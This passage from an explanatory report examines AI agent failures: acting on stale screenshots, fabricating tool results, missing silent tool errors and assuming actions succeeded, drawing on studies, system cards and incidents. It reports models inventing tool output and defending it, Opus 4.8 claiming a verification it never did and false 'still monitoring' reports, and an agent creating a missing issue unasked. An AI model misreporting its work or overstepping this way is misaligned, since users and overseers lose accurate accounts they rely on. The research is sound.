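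Chen and Wang then kept the model call and all the timings the same and changed only which image supplied the click coordinates. In 100 trials at each of several speeds from 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first image always missed, and clicks based on the latest image before the agent committed to the action always hit. The model was therefore right to click the balloon, and the clicks missed only because the image was out of date.

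The experiment uses very simple tasks, and Chen and Wang acknowledge that they tailored the method for updating an action to each task. Buttons in office software rarely drift across the screen, but another of their tasks is closer to everyday use. In it, a banner moves a button two seconds after the page appears. The agent missed the button in all 100 trials when it kept its original coordinates.

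A single figure for delay can cover several faults. Chen and Wang separate the times when the interface changes, the agent receives an image, the agent commits to an action and the program receives that action. An agent can miss an event that appears and disappears between two images. It can act on an old image when a newer one is available, or choose the right action but have the interface change before that action arrives. It can also respond too late, as Qwen3.8-27B did when it took 5.3 seconds to click a notification that lasted 4 seconds. A faster model would help with the last fault but would not make an agent use a newer image it already had.

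### How often the screen changes before the click

Su and colleagues measured how often the delay between screenshot and action matters in ordinary desktop tasks, and the result depends heavily on the definition. Their broad measure counts an action as stale if the screen changes noticeably during that delay. By this measure, 17.4% of steps with MiMo-V2.6-Flash and 17.2% with Qwen3.8-27B were stale. A change counted as noticeable if it affected at least 0.04% of the image, about the area of a toolbar icon on a 1920 × 1080 screen.

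The stricter measure counts a change only if it alters at least 5% of the area around the target of a click or similar action. By this measure, the rates were 1.2% and 1.1%. It misses some harmful changes, since a dialog elsewhere on the screen can take the keyboard focus, and a new price can make a purchase wrong without changing the button. The broad measure includes changes that don't affect the task. The true rate of harmful changes on these tasks probably lies between the two measures, likely nearer the stricter one, since most small changes on a desktop have nothing to do with the next click.

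Su and colleagues describe OSWorld as largely static, with waits long enough to hide many timing failures. They also ran agents on 49 web tasks from DynaCU-Bench, a benchmark of pages that change by themselves, such as live dashboards, carousels and games. When the software did nothing to cancel outdated actions on these tasks, the target had changed before 15.9% of targeted actions, more than ten times the strict rate on the desktop tasks. The benchmark's designers chose those pages because they change, so the rate for ordinary web browsing probably falls between the two.

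## Why do agents report tool results and file contents that never existed?

An agent can also report an observation it never received. A stale screenshot or a table with a missing column gives the model something to read, but a fabricated tool result appears when no tool ran or the tool returned nothing. The model's text may then be the user's only evidence that the tests passed or of what a spreadsheet contains.

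### How a model comes to write the result

A language model writes one token at a time, each a plausible continuation of the text in its context window. Its training text contains many commands followed by their output, in programming tutorials, forum posts and terminal logs. After a command that lists a folder, a list of files is therefore a very likely continuation, and the model can write one with believable names and dates even if the folder doesn't exist.

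The program running an agent normally prevents invented tool results by stopping the model after each tool call and letting it continue only once the real output is in the context window, inside markers that show it came from a tool. This works only if the model stops after the call and a real tool is there to return a result. If the model has no such tool, nothing interrupts it, and it can go on to write the output too. When Anthropic inspected transcripts from models older than its Claude Mythos Preview, it found that they frequently did this, writing an imitation tool call followed by an imitation result, as if a database or a command line had returned it.

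Many commands print nothing when they succeed, so an empty result may mean that the command worked, that a search found nothing, or that the command never ran. The model has to choose one of these explanations, and the user's request and its own plan both make the expected outcome seem more likely.

An agent may report the result it expected even when the tool returned a different one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes this pattern in the company's automated audits. When a tool returned an inaccurate or surprising result, the model typically claimed that it had returned the expected one, as when it reported a tool's 492 as 491.

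When a call returns nothing, no output contradicts what the model expected, so it should be more likely to report its expectation as the result. This is an extrapolation from one maths problem. Unlike a sum, the contents of a file the model has never read can't be worked out, so what it writes will be typical of such files and correct only by luck.

### What separates a real result from an invented one

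Readers can rarely recognize an invented tool result by its wording, but anyone with access to the program's log can usually identify one quickly. In the usual formats for tool calls, each call has an identifier, and the software returns the result with the same identifier. A real result therefore matches a log entry for a call that ran at a certain time. The entry often includes an exit code, the number a command returns to signal how it ended. An invented result has no such entry. This check doesn't catch wrong results from working tools, because those leave a normal entry.

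Most users read the model's closing message instead, where "all 14 tests pass" looks the same whether or not any test ran. The model has a similar problem on later turns, because its earlier text stays in the context window and shapes what it writes next. The markers still show which passages came from tools, but nothing marks whether the model's own statements about tool results are true.

### o3 and GPT-5

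The problem drew wide attention in April 2025, when Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had no way to run code in these conversations, yet it often claimed to have done so and defended the claim when questioned. In one exchange, it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over.

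Transluce suggested several causes, including one specific to reasoning models, which write out private reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's software removed that reasoning from the context window between turns, so when a user asked how the model had arrived at a number, the model no longer had that reasoning to refer to. Like a model given an empty tool result, it was then most likely to continue with a plausible story.

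OpenAI tested for related behaviour when it launched GPT-5 that August. It removed the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images about 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete, including some where the browsing tool was switched off or returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. That fits the explanation above, because training that rewards only answers does little to teach a model to write "the tool returned nothing".

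### Missing tools and missing attachments

Anthropic's own tests allow a longer comparison. It wrote two sets of 500 prompts, each a single request with no follow-up. In the first set, the model had to execute code, read a file, run a shell command or query a database, but didn't have the tool to do so. An honest model would decline and say it lacked the tool. In the second set, part of the prompt was missing. A template had an unfilled placeholder, or the user mentioned an attachment they hadn't included or an earlier conversation that never took place. An honest model would ask for the missing piece.

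Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate on both sets. When it lacked a tool, it consistently said so and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. The company's system card shows the rates in a chart. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card, Mythos Preview avoided fabrication on 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts, compared with 61.8% for Haiku 4.5, 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. On the missing-context prompts, it scored 93.8%, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model, Sonnet 4.6.

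The rise from 26.0% to 84.8% overstates the improvement because Anthropic filtered the prompts for places where Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. For the same reason, Opus 4.6's score doesn't estimate how often it invents results in ordinary use. Opus 4.5 is closely related and may share some of its weaknesses, which might explain why Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, did better than either. Opus 4.6 still responded honestly to about a quarter of the prompts, so the same model can probably respond honestly or hallucinate on the same request.

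Anthropic reran both sets of prompts for its *System Card* on Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). It counted a response as a hallucination if the model led the user to believe that a tool had run and made up the output. Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models compared on the missing-tool prompts. On the missing-context prompts, it scored below Mythos Preview and slightly below Opus 4.7, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

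The cards for two later models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, do not include these sets, so neither has a comparable figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relies on an automated audit, in which an AI judge scored about 3,200 investigations of each model. Its "input hallucination" measure covers inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. Opus 5 did much better than its predecessors at not deceiving users and not leaving out important facts. Input hallucination was the only measure of misleading users on which its average got slightly worse, though the change was within the expected noise.

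The audit is closer to real agent work than a single prompt is, because an investigation generally contains many conversations. But its scores combine how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, and they count misquoting a real file as well as inventing one, so they don't measure how often a model makes up a tool result. On these scores, Opus 5 is roughly level with the models just before it.

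In another test, Anthropic altered ordinary computer-use tasks so that the intended solution was impossible, for example by asking the model to add a tag to a GitHub issue that did not exist. The model should report the problem and wait, but an overeager model might create the issue and tag it without telling the user. Opus 4.8 did this kind of thing less than any earlier Claude model, whether the instructions encouraged or discouraged such initiative. This failure is hard to detect because the agent has created the missing issue, so a fresh look at the screen would show a tagged issue, as the user asked.

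### Cancelled calls in Opus 4.8

Within a week of the Opus 4.8 card, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a user's guide, was collecting complaints about a situation that the 500 prompts don't cover. The guide draws on the public issue tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its author is not affiliated with Anthropic.

Claude Code can run several tool calls from one turn at the same time. According to the guide, when one fails, the program may cancel the others and return their results empty or with a cancellation notice. Opus 4.8 then sometimes writes the output it expected, such as a plausible command result or a note that the work is done. Issue 63538 on the tracker alleges that the model invented a user instruction as well as tool output. If so, the invented instruction is more serious, because an agent treats the user's instructions as permission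 to act. Issue 63884 alleges that the model began reporting results before the parallel tasks had finished.

Very little of this has independent support. By 3 June, the first issue had 15 reactions and the second had 11, but users can react to a report without having reproduced the problem. The guide bases its explanation about cancelled calls on several issues read together, not on a controlled test. It also repeats claims that the trouble stops when users switch back to Opus 4.7, but doesn't give how often it happens with either model. Its author maintains free tools for catching invented results and sells a $19 handbook on the subject, and so has some interest in the problem looking common.

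Anthropic's staff flagged shortcomings by hand in a sample of about 5,600 internal sessions with the final Opus 4.8. Anthropic labelled two of the five published examples as fabrication, meaning that the model invented key details it had never observed. These two examples support the general behaviour, but neither involves cancelled parallel calls, so they don't support the claim that such calls trigger it.

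The model's top score on the missing-tool prompts is also weak evidence against the complaints. In that test, the model has no tools and only has to notice this once. In a coding session, the tools may have already worked hundreds of times, so the model has good reason to expect another result. Someone could settle this by running the same batch of calls many times on both models, with and without a forced cancellation, and counting the invented results.

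### How an invention becomes evidence

The two examples that Anthropic labelled as fabrication show what can happen after the first false statement. In one, a researcher asked Opus 4.8 which model had produced a set of transcripts, because they doubted the accompanying notes, which named Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.8 gave the question to a subagent, a second instance of the model with a narrower task. The subagent could not settle it and returned Opus 4.7, marked as a guess.

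Opus 4.8 checked two side details, dropped the caveat, and told the researcher it had verified that the transcripts came from Opus 4.7. It also said that the Haiku 4.5 entry in its own table was wrong. The researcher asked the colleague who had made the dataset and learned that the entry was right. The invented verification did more damage than a wrong guess would have, because Opus 4.8 used it to overrule a correct record.

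In the other example, a user asked Opus 4.8 to watch several pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and to fix any automated checks that failed. The model kept reporting that it was watching them, but at various times it had not started a monitoring agent, the agent had already exited, or the agent was reading the wrong data source and missing the failures. The user found several of the failures on their own. After the second correction, the model saved a rule about proper monitoring to a memory file, then broke it several times.

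When the user finally asked whether it was really watching, the model said that it was not, and that it had kept writing "running" in its progress summaries after the monitoring had lapsed. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits how the model works, because a context window full of summaries that end in "running" makes another such summary likely, whatever the monitoring agent is doing. Reports like these overlap with false claims to have finished a task, but here the false statement was about monitoring that was supposed to be ongoing.

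### Summaries that lose the doubt

Long sessions make this worse because the agent doesn't keep its full record. When a Claude Code session nears its context window limit, the program replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Later sessions may start from that summary alone.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) follows one case from July 2026. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, started a script to query an outside service one request at a time and save the results to a file. The terminal showed successful replies to the first two queries. A timeout then killed the script before it saved the results, and it exited with code 143, indicating that it had been told to stop. Despite the exit code, the compaction summary recorded both queries as completed and included values from the replies. A new session on Opus 4.6 accepted the summary as fact, as did Claude in a separate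 chat when the author brought up the results. The author then opened the output file and found only 11 failed attempts.

The word "fabricate" in the paper's full title is a little strong, because the replies apparently did appear in the terminal. The false part was the claim that the queries had been completed and saved. According to the paper, the summary treats what appeared on the screen as equivalent to what reached permanent storage. Databases keep the two separate by counting a transaction as complete only once they have written a record of it to storage. The later session could have opened the file, but nothing in the summary gave it a reason to. The summary presented every line the same way, whether it recorded a question from the user or the result of an interrupted command.

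The account leaves the source of the 11 failed attempts unclear. If the timeout killed the script before it wrote to the file, they must have come from another run, but the author doesn't identify one. The author also calls the failure reproducible but documents the full chain only once. Three other incidents from the same two days show the same habit without a killed process. In one, a database synchronisation had been failing silently for twenty days, but the model described it as operational because no error had appeared in its context. In another, the model presented a weeks-old list of files as current.

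All of these cases come from one heavy user, and the main one from a single Windows setup. They show that a summary can report an interrupted command as a confirmed result, but not how often this happens. The author once tried an interrupted run with OpenAI's Codex, which checked the saved files first and correctly told the completed runs from the interrupted ones. The author treats this comparison cautiously because Codex started from a clean environment, while the Claude Code session had been running for hours on several unrelated tasks.

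## Can agents tell when a tool returns a plausible but wrong result?

Suppose an agent asks a banking tool for a customer's balance. The true balance is $2,000, but the tool returns $2,800, correctly formatted and with no error message. If the customer wants to pay a $2,500 invoice, the agent will probably try to make the payment, and it will fail. Unlike a result the agent invented, this one appears in the program's log.

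The agent can notice a silent tool error like this only by comparing the value with something else, such as an earlier balance, a list of transactions or general knowledge. An agent that saw $2,000 a minute ago has a reason to query the tool again, but one that has seen no other figure does not, so we should not expect agents to catch every silent error.

According to Kraishan's summary of *Tools Fail* (Jimin Sun and colleagues, 2024), language models often accepted wrong tool outputs that carried no error signal. The study gave the models a deliberately faulty calculator and also tested them on planning tasks in a simulated physical environment. However, the models judged one output at a time, on request, whereas an agent encounters the error while carrying out a plan.

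### Breaking one tool call at a time

Kraishan's October 2026 experiment tested agents in that situation. It used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated programs such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Half of the tasks had five or more user messages. Kraishan placed a layer of software between the agent and these programs that could spoil one tool call per run, in one of four ways:

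- *Timeout*: the call returns a timeout error.
- *Missing tool*: the software removes a tool and reports it as unavailable.
- *Renamed parameter*: the software rejects the call, as if a developer had renamed one of its inputs.
- *Silent corruption*: the call succeeds, but the software alters the value it returns.

The first three faults give the agent an explicit error message, and the fourth does not.

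The six models were three pairs, each a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). Each model attempted every task twice under each fault and twice with no fault, for 240 runs per model. The two Claude models then repeated all their runs with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. In 226 runs the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool, so Kraishan analysed the other 1,694.

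Another language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It received the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but no information about whether Kraishan had planted a fault. On 92 runs that Kraishan also labelled by hand, the model's labels matched Kraishan's 85.9% of the time.

| Condition (Kraishan) | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a normal run | Extra steps |
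|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the three explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of runs. The rate was almost the same for each error, although each requires a different response. For silent corruption the rate was 58.8%, so agents missed about four wrong values in ten. An operator who monitors only error messages would miss every case of silent corruption.

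### Why the false alarms matter

The 58.8% means little without the rate for normal results, because an agent that always reported a problem would catch every silent error. The judge found that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the 306 normal runs in which the call it examined had succeeded. Agents would therefore probably have reported a problem in some of the corrupted runs even if the values had been correct.

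Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people detect faint signals, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, $d'$. Let $H$ be the share of faulty results that the agent treats as a problem and $F$ the share of normal results that it treats the same way. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A value of zero means that the agent cannot distinguish faulty results from normal ones. The following figures are this reference's own calculation from Kraishan's rates:

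$$d'_{\text{explicit}} = z(0.913) - z(0.268) \approx 1.36 + 0.62 \approx 2.0$$

$$d'_{\text{silent}} = z(0.588) - z(0.268) \approx 0.22 + 0.62 \approx 0.8$$

Given one faulty and one normal result, an agent with these sensitivities would identify the faulty one about 92% of the time for explicit errors and 72% for silent ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

These figures are rough. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, and the rates pool six models that may differ in how readily they report a problem. The 95% confidence interval for silent corruption is 45.7% to 71.2%, which gives a sensitivity anywhere from 0.5 to 1.2 even with the false-alarm rate fixed at 26.8%.

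In some of the normal runs, the simulated programs returned real errors, such as a rejected login or an insufficient balance, without any interference from Kraishan. When the examined call returned such an error, agents acknowledged it 90% of the time. Acknowledging it was the correct response, so Kraishan left these runs out of the 26.8%.

Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel instead of the content a tool returns. This is a little too strong, because agents questioned corrupted values more than twice as often as normal ones. They may also have had no way to recognise some of the errors, since a number that is 20% too high might not contradict anything else in the conversation.

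### Reasoning models, recovery and a reminder to check

Kraishan compared models that reason before answering with their non-reasoning counterparts on the same tasks and faults, in 450 pairs of runs, and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. The gap was 16.6 points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. Only Qwen3's gap is statistically robust, because Claude's disappears under a different statistical model and DeepSeek's could be chance.

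The reasoning models were also 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault. Despite these differences, the two kinds of model recovered about equally often.

The judge could count only what the agent expressed. A reasoning model may notice a fault while reasoning privately and not mention it afterwards, which could explain part of the gap. Three pairs of models are also too few to show that reasoning itself makes agents less observant.

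Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the simulated programs ended in the same state as in a normal run by the same model on the same task. Two normal runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because models vary from one attempt to the next. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%.

The 60.4% for silent corruption is less reassuring than it looks, because a wrong value that the agent only reads can reach the user in its answer while leaving every program in the correct state. If a customer asks only for a balance, an agent that reports the wrong figure of $2,800 has changed nothing in the bank's records, so the run would count as recovered.

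The extra line in the Claude prompt told the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected, but this made almost no difference. Detection of all faults rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reasoning model, both within chance, and detection of silent corruption went from 60.6% to 59.6%. By contrast, a short disclaimer did improve detection in *Tools Fail*. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may have less effect when the model is also carrying out a plan. The test covered one wording and one model family, so it is weak evidence about stronger measures, such as a separate review after each tool call.

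### From noticing an error to correcting it

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traced silent errors through to the final answer in nine e-commerce workflows. These were fixed sequences of tool calls that a company had already deployed for tasks such as recommending products or summarising a live sales broadcast. The researchers ran the workflows on anonymised inputs from production logs and recorded every step.

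These recordings were made into 167 test cases. In each one, the agent receives the user's request and the recorded steps up to a chosen value, then continues on its own for up to 25 steps. Every case has three versions, with the value correct, plausibly wrong, or visibly missing because of a failure, so each model gets the same error at the same point. If the agent repeats the call that produced the wrong value, it gets the uncorrupted response.

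Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The profile tool should return "local sports" as the user's interest, but after an update it returns "blockchain". The label is valid and has some basis in that one video, but the recommendations based on it will be wrong.

The ten models completed 71.6% to 82.7% of tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 50.7% to 56.4% after a visible failure, and 27.7% to 40.3% after a silent error. On average, silent errors reduced a model's success rate to about 42% of its normal level. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate after silent errors and also noticed them most often, in 33.6% of runs, compared with 20.8% to 28.0% for the other models.

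Those noticing rates are far below Kraishan's 58.8%, although several of the models are newer and stronger. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required the agent to identify an anomaly and then act on it, such as by repeating the call. By that standard, models noticed even the visible failures only 46.8% to 59.4% of the time. The agents also inherited the wrong value in a history they had not produced, which may have made them less inclined to question it.

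When agents noticed a silent error, they completed 65.5% of the tasks if they repeated the original call and 38.7% if they did not. Agents repeated the call in fewer than one in ten of the silent-error runs, although doing so never returned the wrong value again.

In one run, a tool gave Qwen3.6-35B a time window that started and ended 140 seconds too late. The model repeated the call, got the correct times and used them to fetch viewers' comments. Later, when other tools returned no speech and no markers for the stages of the broadcast, it replaced the correct times with a guess based on an invented ten-minute "warm-up" period, and picked the wrong final comment.

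In another run, an unnoticed error affected how the model interpreted later evidence. The request mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a battery manufacturer, and asked GLM-5.2 to choose either finance or pets as the subject for recommendations. Zhang and colleagues had changed the category of one article in the user's reading history from stocks to cats. The model then looked at summaries of the user's videos, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking. It treated the lack of finance videos as support for pets and recommended cat food and litter.

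Wrong categories harmed performance the most. When the substituted category was too broad or too narrow, agents noticed it in 9.9% of runs and completed 14.0% of tasks. They noticed shifted numbers more often, in 34.2% of runs, but completed only 22.4% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can check a wrong number against the tool's response, while a wrong category looks odd only to an agent that considers the wider context.

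They also tested a remedy called State Checker, which adds a step where the model considers whether a tool result is trustworthy before using it. Three models reran about half of the cases with it. All three noticed more errors and repeated more calls, and GLM-5.2 repeated calls more than three times as often as before. Task success improved only modestly, and Opus 4.8's did not improve. The method also depends on the second call returning a correct value, which would not happen if the underlying data were wrong.

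Another AI model, GLM-5, judged whether each answer was correct. On 100 sample runs it accepted 69 answers, while a majority of human annotators accepted 89, so the reported success rates are probably too low. GLM-5 scored all three versions, so the differences between their success rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. The labels for whether the agent noticed the wrong result agreed with the human majority in 87 of the 100 runs.

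### Missing data in scientific databases

Kraishan and Zhang and colleagues planted their errors, so their rates measure how agents respond to silent errors, not how often real tools produce them. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for existing errors in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases and software. They used a broader definition, which covers any call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete, altered or ambiguous information without adequately telling the agent or the user.

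An AI coding agent compared the tools' documentation, websites and code to find places where information might go missing. It then wrote queries to expose each suspected failure, such as a request for the disorder score of each part of a protein, and a second agent ran them through ToolUniverse. The researchers checked 198 test cases on 15 biological databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

Of these, 52 arose in the database's application programming interface (API), through which other programs query it. Another 25 arose in the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows the predicted probabilities that a peptide kills microbes and that it damages red blood cells, but its API omits both. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field that identifies which submissions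 count towards a variant's overall classification.

Agents misinterpreted a usable result in only a few cases. In one, an agent using ChIP-Atlas, a database of sequencing experiments, mistook a score for a general measure of confidence, although the documentation defines it as $-10 \log_{10} Q$, where $Q$ measures statistical significance.

Most of these tools returned too little information rather than wrong values, as with the table that lost half its rows. This may be harder to notice than an error like the inflated balance, because a missing field often leaves nothing to compare, while a wrong number can conflict with another number. Singh and colleagues also observed that the agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as a rejected login, but often failed to mention that a tool might have cut off its results. They did not measure this, but it agrees with Kraishan's finding.

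Every test case began with a suspected failure, so the 91 failures out of 198 (46%) do not show how often tool calls fail silently in general, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading them that way. They describe their choice of the 15 databases once as random and once as based on documented signs of failure.

### Flaws the model can inspect

Anthropic tests whether its models report flawed results uncritically, and the scores are much better. The model receives a small code base and must use it to analyse a dataset. Either the data contain a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandles the data, for instance by recording broken measurements as zero. A careful analyst would point out the problem before reporting any result.

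In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model identified the problem in every instance and performed as well as Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page.

Opus 4.8 therefore did about as well as the test allows, yet it noticed only a third of the silent errors in RITE. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. Anthropic describes the planted errors as obvious, and the model can open both the data and the code that processes it. In RITE, the model sees a single plausible value and has to repeat an earlier call to discover the error. Checking data is also a normal part of an analyst's job, while an agent choosing products to recommend has little reason to audit the user's profile.

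Every dataset in Anthropic's test has a flaw, so a perfect score doesn't show how often the model would raise a false alarm about sound data. This problem is clearer in a related test in the same card, where the model has to find out why a computing job is failing, and confusing evidence could lead a careless investigator to take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time, but that conclusion was always to leave the machine alone. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 on this test because it was generally more hesitant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly.

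## Why do agents assume that an action worked?

An agent can be as wrong about something it did as about something it read, such as a wrong balance from a tool. If it submits a return on a shopping site and stops at the confirmation message, it knows that the site replied but not whether the order changed.

### Four events between a command and its result

An agent can confuse four events:

- *Sent*: the model writes a tool call, and the program around it transmits the click, command or request.
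- *Accepted*: the receiving software replies without an error. A website may return HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for a successful request, and a command may end with exit code 0.
- *Took effect*: the environment state changed. The database has a new row, for example, or the disk has a new file.
- *Had the intended effect*: the change is the one the user wanted, in the right place and with the right contents.

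An agent can usually learn from the tool result whether the software accepted its action. It generally needs a postcondition check, a fresh look at the environment after the action, to learn whether the action took effect and whether the effect was the right one. The click meant for WhatsApp's Send button did take effect, but on the status window that covered the button.

In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes a case in which accepted changes did not take effect. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, proposed changes to seven files, two of them new. The user clicked "Accept all", and the agent reported that it had built and tested the feature, and showed output from passing tests. The user then searched the disk and the project's version history and found that neither new file had ever existed.

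When the user asked for an explanation, the agent replied that its file tools return "Created file" as soon as they put a proposed change in a holding area, and that the change is written to disk only when the user accepts it. If so, the message meant only that a change had been proposed. But this doesn't explain why the files were still missing after the user accepted the changes. The disk searches are better evidence than the agent's explanation, although they come from one user's machine.

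### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into "anuraag_xyz project", a folder that did not yet exist. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) told the story as one of permanent data loss, and it became a standard example of an agent that doesn't check its work. Part of that story is probably wrong, but the order of events is fairly clear:

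1. The agent reported that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The command `mkdir` creates a folder, and `..` means the folder one level up.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, in which the asterisk stands for every file. This form of the command leaves subfolders behind, so the agent then tried to move those separately.
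4. It listed the original folder, saw no files, and declared this stage of the work complete.
5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched for the files, failed to find them, and told him that it had lost his data.

The published accounts mention no error message after `mkdir`. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, noted that the command had shown no error, according to a copy of the thread on frontpage. Gemini wrote afterwards that the command had "likely failed silently", and Gupta also concluded that it had failed, but both inferred this from the missing folder. The agent therefore probably received either no output or an ordinary confirmation. In the classic Windows command line, a successful `mkdir` prints nothing, so an empty result would have looked normal.

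### Three files and a missing folder

Gupta's explanation of the data loss depends on how the Windows `move` command treats a destination that does not exist. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. If nothing has that name, `move` takes the last part of the path as a new name for the file. Suppose an agent moves three files, one at a time, to a folder called `project` that was never created:

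| Command | `..\project` before | `..\project` after |
|---|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\project` | Does not exist | A file with the contents of a.txt |
| `move b.txt ..\project` | A file with the contents of a.txt | A file with the contents of b.txt |
| `move c.txt ..\project` | A file with the contents of b.txt | A file with the contents of c.txt |

If nothing prevents overwriting, Windows carries out all three commands. The original folder ends up empty, as it would after a successful move, but only the contents of c.txt survive, in a file named `project` with no extension. If the agent had ended the path with a backslash, as in `..\project\`, Windows would have treated the destination as a folder and reported that it did not exist.

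This probably did not happen to Gupta's files. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that `move` normally asks for confirmation before it replaces a file, except when it runs from a batch file, a saved list of commands. Two added that `move` with an asterisk fails if the destination folder is missing, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". If the files had been overwritten, the last one should have remained under the folder's name, but one reader of the output found no such file. Gupta had written that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and that AI had helped him with the analysis.

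Gupta then withdrew the claim, according to another participant, who quoted his reply on GitHub. He said he had found the files in the top-level folder of his C: drive and apologised for the alarm. He said that Gemini's responses, and later analysis by Gemini and Claude, had misled him. This correction is second-hand, but it fits the other objections. WinBuzzer's article and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* both give the original claim without the correction, and Slashdot also repeated that only the last file survived.

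If the files were on the C: drive, the moves took effect in a place that neither Gupta nor the agent expected. Before the correction, one participant had suggested something similar, that `mkdir` had worked but `..` pointed somewhere unexpected. The agent would then have mistaken the commands' actual effect for the intended one, rather than overlooked a failed command.

After the move, the agent checked the source folder, but this could not reveal the problem. The folder would be empty whether the files had moved correctly, gone to the wrong place, or overwritten one another as they were renamed. The agent needed to list the destination. However, it told Gupta that it could see only files inside the project folder, although its shell commands could apparently move files outside it.

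Its last error was the opposite kind. It told Gupta his files were gone when it had only failed to find them in the places it could search. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an engineer's essay that draws on the transcript, calls this kind of separation from reality "mental model drift". He argues that an agent in this condition should not be trusted to repair the damage. He assumed the files had been destroyed, but his argument still holds once that assumption is corrected, because the agent tried to undo the move while wrong about where it had put the files.

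### Changing the website under the agent

One user's misplaced files can't show how often agents mistake a reply for proof that an action worked. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues) tested this in September 2026 with 519 tasks on seven websites that the researchers hosted. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on the unmodified site and once after the researchers had changed it, for example by adding phishing emails, delaying responses or faking a success message. The user's instruction and the test of success stayed the same. The researchers allowed only changes that a competent user could detect and work around.

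An agent passed a task only if the website's own data ended up in the correct state, whatever the agent claimed. For example, when a task asked it to mark five unread invoice emails as read, the agent had to mark all five and leave every other message unchanged.

To forge a success, software between the browser and the server intercepted the agent's request and returned HTTP status 200, which indicates success, but left the server unchanged. The agent could discover this by looking at the relevant page again. Six agents that received web pages as text failed 70% of 504 runs with forged successes. The failure rate for individual models ranged from 62% to 94%.

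In one of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on a shopping site. It submitted the return, received the forged response, and declared the run finished after 5 of its 40 allowed steps, without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the unmodified site.

The forgery accounts for only part of the 70%. Judging by their overall pass rates, the same six agents failed about 44% of tasks on the unmodified sites and 67% across all types of change, so a forged success was only slightly harder than the average change. The effect of needing to verify is clearer in a wider group of tasks, where the researchers judged that recovery mainly required checking the result of an action. The agents' pass rates fell by 25 to 39 percentage points on these tasks, compared with 18 to 28 points across all tasks.

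The table gives the results for all 519 tasks. It also includes three agents that received only screenshots, which Yin and colleagues call GUI-only agents. The first column of figures was calculated for this report by adding the reported drop to the pass rate after a change.

| Agent | Passed, unmodified site (%) | Passed, changed site (%) | Failed among runs declared finished, changed site (%) |
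|---|---|---|---|
| *Page as text* | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 44.5 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2 | 42.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 35.1 | 65 |
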